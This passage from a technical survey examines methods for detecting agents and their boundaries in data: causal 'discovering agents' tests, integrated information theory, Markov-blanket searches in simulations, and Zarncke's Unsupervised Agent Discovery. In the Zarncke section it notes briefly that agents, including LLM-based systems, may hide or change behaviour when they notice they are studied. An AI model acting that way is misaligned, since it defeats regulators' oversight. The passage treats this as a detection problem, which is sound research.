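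The experimenter also chooses the boundary, the scale and how long to wait for an effect. LuValle and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as "observer-specified" systems, and leave checking whether results hold across plausible boundaries to later work.

Finding an influence also doesn't establish a goal. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers that score identically on their information measures, although one succeeds at its task and another fails. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a warm room and cools a cold one, responds to temperature as reliably as a normal thermostat.

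### Agents as systems that would act differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They therefore look for goals by changing what actions lead to. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

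In their simplest example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The other cases are:

| Ends up on the side it chose | Cheese is on the right | Gets cheese if it chooses right | Gets cheese if it chooses left |
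|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds will switch to the left in the second and third rows.

Kenton and colleagues call the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese object-level variables. Each also has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the new position is how slippery the ice is, for getting the cheese it is how often the cheese is on each side, and for the choice it is the mouse's policy. Researchers who study causes often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. Moving the cheese, for example, doesn't make the ice more slippery. But it does change the mouse's policy, and the method is designed to find exceptions of this kind.

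The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. Lifting the mouse onto the left square once, after it has chosen, gives it no chance to adapt. Making the floor icier on every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about that. (*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to agents that each know about only some of the interventions.)

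Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm draws the causal graph. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes too. In the mouse example, the algorithm draws arrows to the policy from both the cheese's location and the slipperiness.

The algorithm then has to separate what the mouse wants from what is only useful for getting it. Suppose an experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from the cheese by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect in its case, and the policy still responds to where the cheese usually is. The arrow from the cheese's usual location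 to the policy is called terminal if it also disappears when the mouse's choice has no effect on anything, for example because the mouse is carried to a random square whatever it chooses.

A second algorithm identifies the agents. It labels a variable a decision if the variable's mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a goal if the mechanism sends one. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph under five assumptions, including that agents always respond as well as they can. A third algorithm derives the arrows between mechanisms from a graph of decisions and goals. The method finds no agents in a chain where X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to another.

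A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most programs that have finished training. The boundary of an agent can therefore extend far beyond the physical device and back in time to include its designers.

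### One agent or two

An actor-critic program is a harder case. Its two components learn together. The critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's goal is a high prediction for the action it takes, while the critic's goal is to make its predictions match the actual rewards.

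Suppose the first of two actions leads to a good state 10% of the time, and the second does so 50% of the time. A good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a bad state does so with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts an expected reward of 0.26 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the actor takes the second.

Suppose an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions. The critic's predictions also swap, and the actor switches to the first action. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor keeps taking the second action. An arrow therefore runs from the workings of the world to the critic and another from the critic to the actor, but none runs directly from the world to the actor. The terminal arrows connect the actor to the prediction and the critic to its accuracy. No terminal arrow connects one pair to the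 other, so the algorithm finds two agents.

Neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its goal, although the program as a whole clearly pursues it. Kenton and colleagues also analyse a simpler graph that leaves out the critic and both components' goals, keeping only the action, the state and the reward. In this graph, swapping the effects of the actions changes the actor's choice, and there is no variable in between to hold fixed. The method therefore finds one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues call both the detailed and the simpler graph accurate.

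Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the one-agent model is a valid simplification of the two-agent model. The two models predict the same actions, states and rewards for every intervention that both can represent. Abel and colleagues' comparison with physics lacked a rule for converting between frames, and this result partly supplies one. The conversion works in only one direction, because nobody could recover the critic from the one-agent model. "One agent" and "two agents" can both be correct descriptions, just as a passenger can be moving at both 1 and 31 metres per second, depending on the frame of reference.

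Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on what an observer can do by grouping things. If none of the parts adapts to its circumstances, then no variable made by combining them will adapt either, provided the simpler model keeps all the detail about that variable's causes. Nobody can make an agent by lumping rocks together. (The result excludes trivial agents, whose goal is equally satisfied by every outcome.)

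Two agents can share a goal and still be separate. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person by working out what she wants from what she does. The person and the robot have the same goal, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake. An example from Jørgensen and colleagues helps explain why. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both.

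If each player instead chooses assuming the other will adapt, they always reach 1 and 1, and the pair counts as one agent. The payoffs and the connections between the players are the same in both versions, so whether they form one agent depends on how each takes the other into account. A measure of how strongly they affect each other could miss this.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well a group can be modeled as a single agent. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much pollution to allow, then changed the citizens' preferences. When each country adopted its median vote, a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with 89% less error than assuming that nothing had changed. With a voting system designed to make people report their preferences honestly, the error was 95% lower. When each country let a randomly chosen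 citizen decide, the error was 9% higher. Some of the error in that last case probably comes from the random draw, which would make any country hard to predict.

### What the modeller supplies

Kenton and colleagues state that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is labelled the decision and correct readings the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Abel and colleagues use this caveat to support their own argument.

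Each of these labels is a reasonable description of what the designer is doing. In the comments on a forum post about the method, also titled *Discovering Agents*, a coauthor expected that using coarser variables would often change the number of agents but not whether there is any agency, though they had no results to support this. If this is right, whether a system contains an agent depends much less on the observer than the agent's boundary does.

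Commenters on the post raised the more basic problem that the modeller also decides which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. Suppose a robot mouse with a camera learned to find cheese that was always on the left, then stopped learning. It may still go right if it sees the cheese on the right. A modeller who says its policy changed from "go left" to "go right" would count it as an agent, while one who says it kept the policy "go to the cheese" would not.

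The author replied that repetition naturally separates mechanisms from ordinary variables. If the mouse plays the same game many times, a change that lasts across rounds is a change to a mechanism, and a change within one round affects only an ordinary variable. This is a good answer for the mouse, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. For a language model, a round could be one reply or a whole conversation. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but it can adapt to what it learns early in the conversation, so the choice of round could determine whether it is an agent.

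The method also treats adaptation as immediate. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy only after learning has finished, but a real mouse has to slip many times before it learns about the ice, so an observer might find no agent after ten trials and find one after a thousand. Two agents that keep adapting to each other might never settle on fixed policies. In a later post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the speed of adaptation as one of several dimensions of agency. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. This is better than ignoring speed, but the time scale can also change where the agent ends, because the fur is an adaptation of the species and not of any one animal.

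The method can also reveal that one agent is steering another. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content and is scored on predicted clicks, using a model of what each user thought before seeing the recommendations. How people's opinions respond to content can affect the program's policy, even though the program seems to have no reason to change those opinions. If engineers built the click predictor from past users' behavior, that response affects the predictor, which then affects the policy. The arrows between mechanisms show this route, which the ordinary causal graph leaves out.

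The method can also miss an agent that can achieve its goal only through another agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's goal. The first can affect its own goal only by changing how the second behaves, as when someone does a favour in the hope of getting one back. The algorithm wrongly classifies the first agent's decision as an ordinary event, because its assumptions rule out this kind of strategy.

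The second algorithm gives yes-or-no answers, so it counts something as a decision even if it responds only slightly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded score instead, based on how well someone could predict a system's behavior by assuming that it achieves a given goal to some extent and otherwise acts as randomly as possible.

The method is a long way from practical use. Ruling out an arrow from one variable to another requires trying every combination of the other variables' values. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 ordered pairs to test and 262,144 combinations for each. The author who replied to the comments guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but only the number of pairs grows that slowly. The same author thinks the method's main value is conceptual, because an experiment that could be run in principle makes the question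 clearer.

Even a perfect version of the method would not find the mouse's physical boundary, because the model begins with a variable for "the mouse's choice". Whoever builds the model must already have identified the mouse and be able to track it. The method determines which decisions and goals go together, but not which parts of the world make the decisions.

### Borders that are supposed to need no observer

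Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, does try to find those parts. According to the theory, every experience is definite, meaning it includes some things and not others. Whatever physically supports an experience must therefore also have a definite border, and that border can't depend on somebody else's point of view.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current procedure. It starts with a list of units and the probability of each possible next state after an experimenter puts the units into each possible present state. To test a candidate group, the experimenter holds everything outside it in its current state. The power of the group's present state over its next state is

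p(next | present) × log₂ [ p(next | present) / p(next) ]

where p(next) is an average over every possible present state, all weighted equally. The theory uses the next state for which this is highest, and does a similar calculation for past states. Equal weights are meant to keep the observer out of it, because the frequencies that somebody happened to record don't matter.

The first factor in the formula penalizes uncertainty, so larger groups don't always score higher. Suppose units are arranged in a ring and each copies its neighbour. If they copy correctly 90% of the time, a ring of two scores 1.37 bits and a ring of three scores 1.85 bits. If they copy correctly only 60% of the time, a ring of two scores 0.19 bits and a ring of three scores 0.17 bits. In this respect the formula improves on Krakauer and colleagues' measure A*, which never falls when a system grows.

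The theory's next step is to test whether the group is one thing by dividing it into parts, replacing the influence between them with noise, and measuring how much power is lost. The loss from the least damaging cut, adjusted for the size of the cut, is the group's integrated information, φ. Two groups that barely interact therefore have a low φ when taken together.

A cut can remove influence in only one direction. If a sensor sends signals to a network and receives none, cutting the influence from the network to the sensor changes nothing, so the sensor and network together have a φ of zero. This places the sensor outside the border, whereas most people who apply Markov blankets to agents would make it part of the boundary. The actor-critic graph also has no loops, so every group of two or more of its variables has a φ of zero, but Kenton and colleagues' test finds one or two agents in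 the same graph.

Many overlapping groups can have a φ above zero, so the theory keeps the group with the highest φ and excludes every group that overlaps with it. In an example with three units, a and B together score 0.17, all three score 0.13 and a alone scores 0.06, so the border goes around a and B. *System Integrated Information* (2022) repeats the search on the remaining units, which divides the world into systems that don't overlap. The same rule is supposed to determine the grain, for instance whether the real units are single nerve cells or large groups of them.

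Researchers have used the theory to look for borders in models of living things. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes a simulated creature whose control network contains a smaller group of parts that is integrated, although the network as a whole is not. The paper calls this group a brain within the brain. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) reports causal borders in a model of the network that controls cell division in yeast.

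### What happens as the coupling gets stronger

Suppose two groups of units have φ values of 0.5 and 0.3 and no connection between them. Separating them costs nothing, so the pair has a φ of zero and there are two systems. Now suppose someone gradually strengthens the connections in both directions, and the φ of the pair rises. At 0.49 there are still two systems. At 0.51 there is one, and neither of the original groups has a border of its own any more. (In practice, the groups' own values would probably change too, and a different combination of units might win.)

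In the two-bit example, the measures changed smoothly, so somebody had to choose a threshold. Here, comparing overlapping groups provides one. But strong coupling does not always merge two systems. If all influence runs one way, as from a master clock to the platform clocks, the φ of the whole stays at zero however strong the influence is.

Under the theory, a tiny change in a connection could make two things stop existing as separate systems, which seems strange. Its defenders answer with the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They also argue, in *Consciousness* (2014), that overlapping systems would count the same causal difference more than once.

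Neither answer is convincing for agents in general. A liver cell and the person it belongs to can both regulate themselves, and counting both as agents doesn't require adding up their effects. If φ were higher for the whole person than for any of the cells, the rule would deny the cells borders of their own. If φ were higher for the cells, the person would have no border, which would be worse. The theory needs a single border because it holds that experience is definite. Someone looking for agents, with no view about what they experience, doesn't have that reason to rule out agents inside agents.

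### Cost, grain and the choice of units

The search quickly becomes impossible as the number of units grows, because it has to cover as many groups as a search with Krakauer and colleagues' measures, and most groups also have many possible cuts. With 20 units that are each on or off, the table of transition probabilities alone has about a trillion entries. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, which can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. Albantakis and colleagues apply the full procedure only to very simple simulated networks. This makes the theory very hard to use, but it doesn't refute the claim that borders are intrinsic, because a border could exist even if no one could calculate it.

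Revisions to the theory raise more doubt about which borders it implies. Earlier work found that a pair of units had more causal power when treated as a single larger unit. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) repeated the analysis with an updated measure and found that the result depends on how deterministic the pair is. The correct grain, or level of detail, could still be a fact about the world, but what the theory implies changed while the system stayed the same. *System Integrated Information* gives the rule for choosing a grain but, for simplicity, does not search across grains.

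The most serious objection is that the result depends on the initial units. Suppose two switches, A and B, exchange settings at every step. Each one's next setting comes entirely from the other, so under the theory one border encloses both. The same switches can be described, with no information lost or added, by A and a new variable, M, which records whether the two settings differ. Exchanging the settings never changes whether they differ, so M depends only on itself. M still affects A, but A doesn't affect M, so the pair has a φ of zero. A and M each help to determine their own next state, so under the theory they now count as two systems.

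Albantakis and colleagues answer this kind of objection with what they call atomism. They say the analysis should ideally start from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, so that it leaves nothing out. But an experimenter can manipulate M, the difference between the two switches, while leaving A alone, by flipping B. The switches seem more basic than M because each is in one place. As with the temperatures of the two rooms, ruling out the strange description requires an assumption about locality.

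Albantakis and colleagues also accept that, in practice, a causal model will be neither complete nor built from the smallest units. If there is one correct list of smallest units, the theory's borders could be independent of any observer. Until someone has that list, researchers applying the theory must choose the units themselves, and the borders they find depend on that choice.

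## Computer simulations that search for agents in unlabelled data

To find a border with integrated information theory, researchers must first list the units. Several researchers have instead simulated a small world, recorded what happens in it, and tried to find the agents, or at least the objects, without labels showing which measurements belong together. The programmer often knows what the answer should be, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

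### Friston's particle soup

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, simulated 128 particles that drift towards a common centre and jostle one another there. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that fluctuate chaotically. Particles repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states are in step. Particles within one unit of distance also alter each other's electrochemical states, but Friston prevented a random third of the particles from influencing others in this way.

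After 2,048 simulated seconds, he built a matrix, A, that records which particles had influenced which at any time in the last 256 seconds. He then calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms pick out a particle's children, its parents and the other parents of its children, as in the usual recipe for a Markov blanket. The main eigenvector of B scores each particle by how strongly it belongs to the most densely connected cluster. Friston called the eight highest-scoring particles the interior and read their blanket off B. That put 38 particles in the blanket and left 82 outside.

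Particles in the soup influence only their neighbours, so any densely connected group will be close together and surrounded by the particles it interacts with. This makes it less impressive that the picture looks like a cell, with the interior particles clustered together and the blanket around them.

In separate runs, Friston also muted the interior, sensory or active particles, and each time the cluster broke up within 512 seconds. This is better evidence because the intervention shows that the arrangement depends on the influence of its parts. However, he compared these runs only with an undamaged soup. Muting a similar number of particles elsewhere would have shown whether this cluster was special.

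Bruineberg and colleagues see the soup as an early case of mistaking a model for the thing it models. They also object that A includes electrochemical influences but omits physical pushes and pulls, and that Friston doesn't justify this. Friston writes that both kinds of influence share the same matrix, which depends on the particles' positions. But muted particles still push others, and A records no influence from them. If a muted particle pushes on a particle that the interior also affects, the muted particle is another parent of one of the interior's children and so belongs in the blanket, but A can leave it out.

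Biehl points out that the number eight is arbitrary and that the procedure always finds exactly one interior, however many clusters there are. The procedure also gives no reason to regard the interior at one moment as the same thing as the interior at the next. Suppose the soup contains two separate clumps of eight particles, one slightly more densely connected than the other. The procedure picks the denser clump. If the other clump then gains a few links and becomes the denser one, the interior switches to eight different particles, even though both clumps are still there.

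Friston acknowledged that a system can have many Markov blankets. He suggested that living things might be the ones whose blankets vary least, but noted that low variation isn't enough to distinguish them, because a stone varies very little too.

### Labels that change over time

Friston also wrote that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because moving gas destroys any pattern of interactions among its molecules almost at once. Beck and Ramstead think he is mistaken because he ties the blanket to particular pieces of matter. Their algorithm labels every measured element as inside, boundary or outside, and the label can change from moment to moment. An element can't go from inside to outside without first being part of the boundary.

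The algorithm also assumes three small sets of hidden variables, one for each label. The inside and outside sets can affect each other only through the boundary set. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the hidden variables and estimating the hidden variables from the labels, until the two are consistent.

If heat passes only between neighbouring points on a fuse, any stretch of the fuse has a Markov blanket, whether or not that stretch is burning. Beck and Ramstead choose among these blankets by preferring simple dynamics, a preference that comes from Bayesian statistics.

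Two models of a coin illustrate this. In one, the coin is fair. In the other, which is more flexible, the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If ten flips give six heads, the probability of that exact sequence is 1 in 1,024 under the fair-coin model and 1 in 2,310 under the flexible one. The flexible model does worse because it spreads its probability over many results that didn't happen. If nine of the ten flips had been heads, the sequence would have been about nine times more probable under the flexible model. Extra flexibility therefore improves a model's score only when it explains the data well enough to outweigh the effect of spreading the probability more widely.

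Applied to the fuse, the same preference favors treating the flame as one moving thing, since a few variables then describe the whole fuse. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each simulation and kept the run with the best score. Three of the simulations came out like this:

| Simulated world | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | Swinging balls | Balls in the middle of a collision | Balls at rest |
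| Newton's cradle, next most common | Balls swinging on one side | Balls at rest | Balls swinging on the other side |
| Burning fuse | The burning zone | Its front and back edges | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | A point circling on one side | The crossing between sides | The same point circling on the other side |

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When a ball at one end swings in and hits the row, the ball at the far end swings out. In the most common result, the "object" is whatever is swinging, so it moves from the ball on the left to the ball on the right. Biehl complained about this jump, but it seems reasonable here because people also see one swing passing through the row. Under the rule about labels, a swinging ball joins the boundary during the collision before it counts as outside, which makes the transition orderly. The rule doesn't determine whether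 the swing on the left and the swing on the right are the same object.

Both results for the cradle match ways people see it, and they put the boundary in different places. The algorithm finds one of them more often, but that doesn't make the other wrong.

The fuse is the most convincing case. The data were temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points, none of which was itself the flame. The algorithm found the flame, followed it along the fuse, and stopped labelling any points as inside the object when the flame went out. It sometimes settled on worse answers, such as treating the burnt part as the object and the flame as its boundary, but these scored lower.

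In the Lorenz attractor, a single point circles on one side for a while and then crosses to the other. The labels mark phases in its movement, so the label "inside" need not mean that one thing is inside another. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as a single object that changes its identity.

Something similar happened with their simulated cell, in which scattered particles gather into a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating tails. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects but used five: the disordered particles, the early membrane, the later membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It counted the membrane as two objects because the membrane's behavior changed. By that standard, Clark's caterpillar and butterfly would also be two objects.

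Beck and Ramstead say that good labels make observations less surprising to whoever uses them, and they don't claim that their labels have metaphysical significance. But the current version of their algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, partly because it uses linear equations and treats everything those equations don't capture as noise. With better equations, different labels might turn out to be simplest.

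### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

A flame doesn't pursue a goal, so detecting one doesn't amount to detecting an agent. Gunnar Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit that researches AI alignment, is working on a method he calls Unsupervised Agent Discovery. According to the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Gunnar Zarncke*, he wants to find agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance. One intended use is to let regulators detect agents without relying on what a system's designers say about it.

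Zarncke published a first version in December 2025, along with a simulation to test it on. The simulation contains a chosen number of simple agents in a shared environment. Each is a state machine, meaning that it has a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. The data are a long table of numbers, with one column for each variable and nothing to show which agent a column belongs to. The program then does the following:

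1. It discards variables that hardly change.
2. It calculates the mutual information between the remaining variables and groups those that share the most, until it has a chosen number of clusters.
3. It tests whether each cluster has an approximate Markov blanket.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and returns to step 2.
5. It sorts the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treats everything else as external.

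If V is a cluster's internal variables, S its sensory variables, A its active variables and E everything outside, the test in step 3 amounts to

I(V′; E′ | V, S, A) ≤ ε

where V′ and E′ are the next states of V and E. Once someone knows the cluster's present state, what happens next inside it should say almost nothing about what happens next outside. The tolerance, ε, is the amount of leakage the program will accept. Zarncke includes it because he thinks agents whose boundaries didn't leak at all could not learn or cooperate. He suggests setting it at whatever level gives the best predictions of the inside from the outside.

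### Agents that share a charger

When Zarncke's simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one.

Two robots that share a charger show how this can happen. At each step, each robot independently needs charging with some probability. The charger can serve only one robot at a time, so if both need it, a coin flip decides. Neither robot senses the other or sends it anything. But if one robot needed charging and didn't get it, the other must have been charged. Treating whether a robot was charged as its next internal state, the leakage is:

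| Chance that each robot needs charging | Leakage per step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 bits |
| 10% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0.41 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the robots count as two agents when each needs the charger 10% of the time but not when each needs it half the time, even though their design and goals are the same in both cases.

With a larger tolerance, the busy robots would count as separate agents, but a single robot could also count as two. If a robot's navigation and battery management share less than half a bit of information at each step, they could count as separate agents under a tolerance of half a bit.

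The result also depends on what the data include. Suppose the charger signals its decision to both robots one step before charging begins, and the table has a column for each robot's receiver. Each robot's next state then follows from its own sensory variable, so the leakage is zero. Without those columns, the same two robots would count as one agent.

The program can also merge interacting agents before the test begins. Suppose one robot speaks and another listens. The speaker's output and the listener's microphone reading may be almost identical, so they share more information with each other than either does with the rest of its own robot. Clustering by mutual information would then group the loudspeaker with the microphone, splitting both robots. If that cluster fails the test, the program tries fewer clusters, never more, so it tends to produce units that are too large, as does a search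 for informational closure.

Zarncke thinks it makes sense that the test merges agents that interact, because the test measures near-independence and interacting agents are not independent. Predicting either of the busy robots well requires keeping track of the other, so "one system" is the right answer for someone who wants to know which parts of a world can be predicted separately.

Merging the two robots into one agent is the wrong answer for someone who wants to count the things pursuing goals. Kenton and colleagues test for agents by looking for systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. By that test, each robot could be an agent whose goal is to charge its own battery, and the two compete for the charger. A method that merges competitors would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know which systems are working against each other.

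Zarncke seems to accept this. He writes that the boundary of an effective agent will be where the agent can have an effective policy linking its inputs to its outputs, though the boundary won't be perfectly tight. Having such a policy is a better criterion for agents than low leakage, but the program doesn't yet apply it. An observer would also have to say what a policy must achieve to be effective.

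### Devices that behave identically

The program also merges agents that behave identically, even if they have no influence on each other. In Zarncke's example, solar panels in different places all respond to sunlight in the same way. The program put them in one cluster, which passed the blanket test. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

The merger probably comes from the clustering, not the blanket test. Suppose two panels each have a sensor, which shows whether it is sunny or cloudy, and a controller, which copies the sensor one step later. Sun and cloud are equally common, and the weather stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. At any moment, the two sensors share 1 bit of information, and so do the two controllers. But a sensor shares only 0.53 bits with its own panel's controller, because the controller is a step behind. If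 the program compares readings from the same moment and forms two clusters, it will put the two sensors in one and the two controllers in the other.

A single panel would have passed the blanket test. Its controller's next state can be predicted with certainty from its sensor reading, so nothing outside the panel adds any information. The test therefore allows each panel to count as an agent, and all the panels together to count as one. The program reports the larger unit because it groups the variables before testing them.

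Treating the panels as one agent is reasonable for some purposes, such as predicting them all, which takes only one description. Functional decision theory treats two copies of a program the same way. But the panels are separate in a way that matters to an engineer, because shading one would leave the others unaffected. If nobody ever shades a panel, the readings can't show this, just as they couldn't show the coupling between two bits that had come to agree.

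In a real recording, a bird might land on one panel and briefly separate its readings from the others. The program handles this kind of evidence worst. Zarncke found that it misclassifies variables that rarely change unless there are a great many samples, and he adjusted his simulated agents so that they had none. A smoke alarm that stayed silent throughout the recording would share no information with anything, so the program would discard it at step 1, even though the alarm's purpose is to respond to a rare event.

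### What the method still lacks

Zarncke proposes further measures that the program doesn't yet calculate. An internal variable would count as memory if its past values help to predict the agent's next internal state, beyond what the rest of the agent's present state predicts. One agent would count as modelling another if something in its memory helps to predict the other's actions. This could distinguish agents that merely influence each other from agents that also keep track of each other, which leakage alone doesn't do. But the program would first have to identify the two as separate agents, and agents that track each other closely are among those it is most likely to merge.

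He also lists several obstacles to using the method on real data. Observers often can't see inside the agents they care about, and some agents may have reasons to hide. A common cause that nobody recorded can make separate agents look like one. Agents may change during the recording, perhaps because they have noticed that someone is studying them. He worries especially about systems built on large language models, which may run across several computers and depend on human operators. The search also requires a great deal of computation as the number of variables grows.

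Zarncke replies to this last problem that people learn to recognize agents in complicated surroundings, so it must be possible. That is encouraging, but people don't work from unlabelled tables. They see where things are, which rules out many strange groupings, and they can prod something to see whether it reacts. Zarncke mentions prodding as a promising direction but left it for later.

### A flock as one agent

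Some simulations search for agents made of other agents. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated 100 birds on a grid. Each bird faces one of four directions and infers its own heading from those of its neighbours. Over a few steps, the birds begin to face the same way. Maisto and colleagues describe the flock as an agent with its own Markov blanket.

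The search for the blanket starts by linking birds that face the same way at least once during a period, giving more weight to pairs that match more often. A standard method for splitting networks then gives each bird a score. Birds with large positive scores are inside the flock, those with large negative scores are outside, and those near zero are the blanket. The cut-off is typically set so that the 10% to 20% of birds with scores closest to zero form the blanket.

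This procedure would find a blanket even if there were no flock. With 100 birds, 10 to 20 of them become the boundary whatever they are doing. Two birds that choose directions at random for six steps have an 82% chance of matching at least once, so even unrelated birds usually have some link. Reversing the signs of all the scores would leave them equally valid but swap the flock with everything outside it. Maisto and colleagues have found a group of birds that tend to face the same way, but they don't describe any test of conditional independence, so the boundary may not be a Markov blanket.

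They then added a predator, which appears for one step early in the simulation and again at step 35, after a large flock has formed. Birds that sense it flee in random directions, and their alarm spreads to their neighbours. The birds' alignment collapsed faster the second time, and Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. But alarm spread in the same way both times. The birds were still lining up when the predator first appeared, so they had much less alignment to lose than they did the second time, which could explain at least part of the difference.

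Two birds together can provide information about the predator's location that neither provides alone, as with the lamp and the two coins. The most interesting result is that pairs up to five squares apart provided significant information of this kind after the second predator appeared, whereas only adjacent pairs did after the first.

Maisto and colleagues call this collective knowledge. The result shows that information about the predator is spread across the birds, and over longer distances once they have lined up. But the analysis covers all 4,950 pairs of birds, including pairs that cross the supposed boundary of the flock, so it does not show where the flock ends. It also measures what an observer who can see both birds in a pair could work out, which does not establish whether the flock uses the information. One way to test that would be to scramble the joint pattern while leaving each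 bird's own behavior unchanged.

### A boundary that grows and shrinks

In the simulations so far, a boundary can move because different matter takes on the same role. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, describe a boundary that moves outward to include part of the environment and then retreats. Their simplest world has three on-off units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects both the environment and the sensor. They locate the boundary using an earlier version of integrated information theory, which gives a group of units a score called Φ.

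When the connection from the motor back to the sensor is weak, the border encloses all three units. When the connection is strong, the sensor depends mostly on the motor, and the border encloses only those two. At a strength of about 1.1, the border alternates between these positions as the units switch on and off, even though the connections stay fixed. This happens because Φ depends on the system's current state.

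Aguilera and colleagues propose that this movement is a sign of agency, because the system opens and closes its connection to its surroundings. Their measure is

⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three units, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If the smaller group is ahead by 0.1 half the time and behind by 0.1 the other half, the measure is 0.1. If it is always ahead by 0.1, the measure is zero.

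Aguilera and colleagues then evolved agents with the same structure to stay in the light in a world of two squares, where the light switches sides at random about once every 32 steps. They repeated this for 36 strengths of the connections between agent and environment, and examined the 20 best agents at each strength. At most strengths, the border of most agents stayed where it was, but at a strength of about 1, most of the best agents had a moving border. They suspect that the task is possible but hard at this strength, so an agent has to combine noisy input with its internal state.

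This fits Clark's claim that an agent's boundary can change while it acts, and it shows that the change needn't come from the observer. But it doesn't support measuring agency by how much the boundary moves. Many agents scored zero on this measure even though they did as well as any at their task. It also implies that an agent with a stable boundary has no agency, which is the reverse of what Barandiaran and colleagues would say about a cell. The moving boundary is better understood as one way of coping with a particular level of coupling.

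### When the programmer knows the answer

Researchers who know what is in a simulation can catch a search program's mistakes. Zarncke could see that his program had merged several agents because he had written them separately. With data from an unfamiliar system, the same output might have looked like one large agent.

The "correct" number of agents in a simulation depends partly on how someone wrote the code. Suppose one state machine has three states and another has four. A programmer could replace them with a single machine that has 12 states, one for each combination, and it would produce exactly the same data. A program that reported one agent from that data would be right only if the single machine had produced it.

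One version may still be simpler than the other. If neither machine affects the other, separate tables of rules need three rows for the first and four for the second, or seven in all, while a table for the combined machine needs 12. If each machine's next state depends on the present state of both, each separate table may need 12 rows, and keeping them apart no longer saves anything. So we have a reason to count two machines when they are independent, whatever the programmer had in mind, but it gets weaker as the coupling between them gets stronger.

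Simulations also come with variables already defined, which may not be true of real data. Friston started with particles and Maisto and colleagues started with birds, while Aguilera and colleagues had already named the sensor, the motor and the environment. The burning fuse simulation comes closest to a search without predefined parts, but its programmers still chose what to measure and how finely.

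A blind trial would be a harder test. One team would build several simulated worlds, some with agents that compete or cooperate and some with no agents at all, and a second team would search the data for agents without seeing the code. The worlds without agents matter most, because if a method finds a boundary in every world, its results can't be used to judge whether a boundary exists.

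## What living things show about boundaries that are held, moved or lost

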